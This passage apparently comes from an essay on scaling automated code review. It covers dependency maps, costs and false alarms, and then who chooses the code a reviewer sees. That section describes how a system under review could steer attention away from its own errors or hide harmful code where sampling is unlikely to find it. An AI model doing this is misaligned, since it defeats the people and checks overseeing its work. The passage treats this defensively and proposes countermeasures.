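None of these passes can reliably find a defect that spans two parts, such as a function that returns Greenwich time in one part and a caller in another that expects local time. Each half looks correct by itself. With 60 parts there are 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs. Reading every pair together takes 177 million tokens, or about $1,400 in new input, and produces 3,540 false alarms at two per pass. It would still miss defects that involve three parts, and there are 34,220 sets of three.

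A dependency map, which records what other code each part uses, makes the job manageable. If each part calls code in five others, at most 300 pairs have a direct link. Reading those pairs takes 30 million tokens, costs $240 and produces 600 false alarms, of which 60 remain after the checker runs. Reading only the linked functions would take far fewer tokens. Cloudflare uses such a map to trace faults from one repository into others that depend on it, and says that many bugs appear where components meet.

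The map can miss links that run through a settings file, a database field or a name assembled at run time. To catch more of these, a supervisor could include the shared settings in every pass and have a model read a random selection of the pairs that the map shows as unlinked. Short summaries of each part would be a poor substitute for the map, given how much Sam-Bodden's summaries left out.

### Who decides what the reviewer sees

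Most of these clauses let the reviewer skip most of the code. If the system under review helps choose what the reviewer reads, it can direct attention away from its own mistakes, a problem the original rule seems to avoid. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because an agent that never thought of due_date while making its repair will also leave it off the list of relevant functions. A system that did intend to deceive could put harmful code where it expected nobody to look.

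Loading everything only partly solves this, because the author's comments and description remain in the reviewing model's context. In the Selenium case, they misled every model that Yang and colleagues tested, even though the faulty code was also in the context.

It is better to have someone else set the scope. A program can list the callers, a person can name the sensitive areas, and a different model can do the review. Cloudflare already uses one model to find bugs and another to judge them. People and models also miss different things. Human reviewers caught 50% of the bugs in CRBugBench, a figure determined by how the researchers selected the bugs. Opus 5 caught 71.9%, and together they caught 82.1%. The reviewer could also judge the code before seeing the author's description, though this is untested.

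Random samples can check what the chosen scope leaves out. Suppose a checker reads 60 randomly chosen files from the unexamined ones and finds no problems. If it recognises every problem it sees, the manager can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unexamined files contain one. If it recognises only half, she can say with the same confidence only that fewer than 10% do.

Sampling can therefore detect a reviewer that habitually overlooks problems, but it is unlikely to catch a single well-hidden defect. If one file among 1,000 contains harmful code, a sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including it, and a checker that recognises half of all problems has a 3% chance of catching it by reading that sample. To guard against such a defect, reviewers should read every file more than once, and the system that wrote the code should not help divide up the work.
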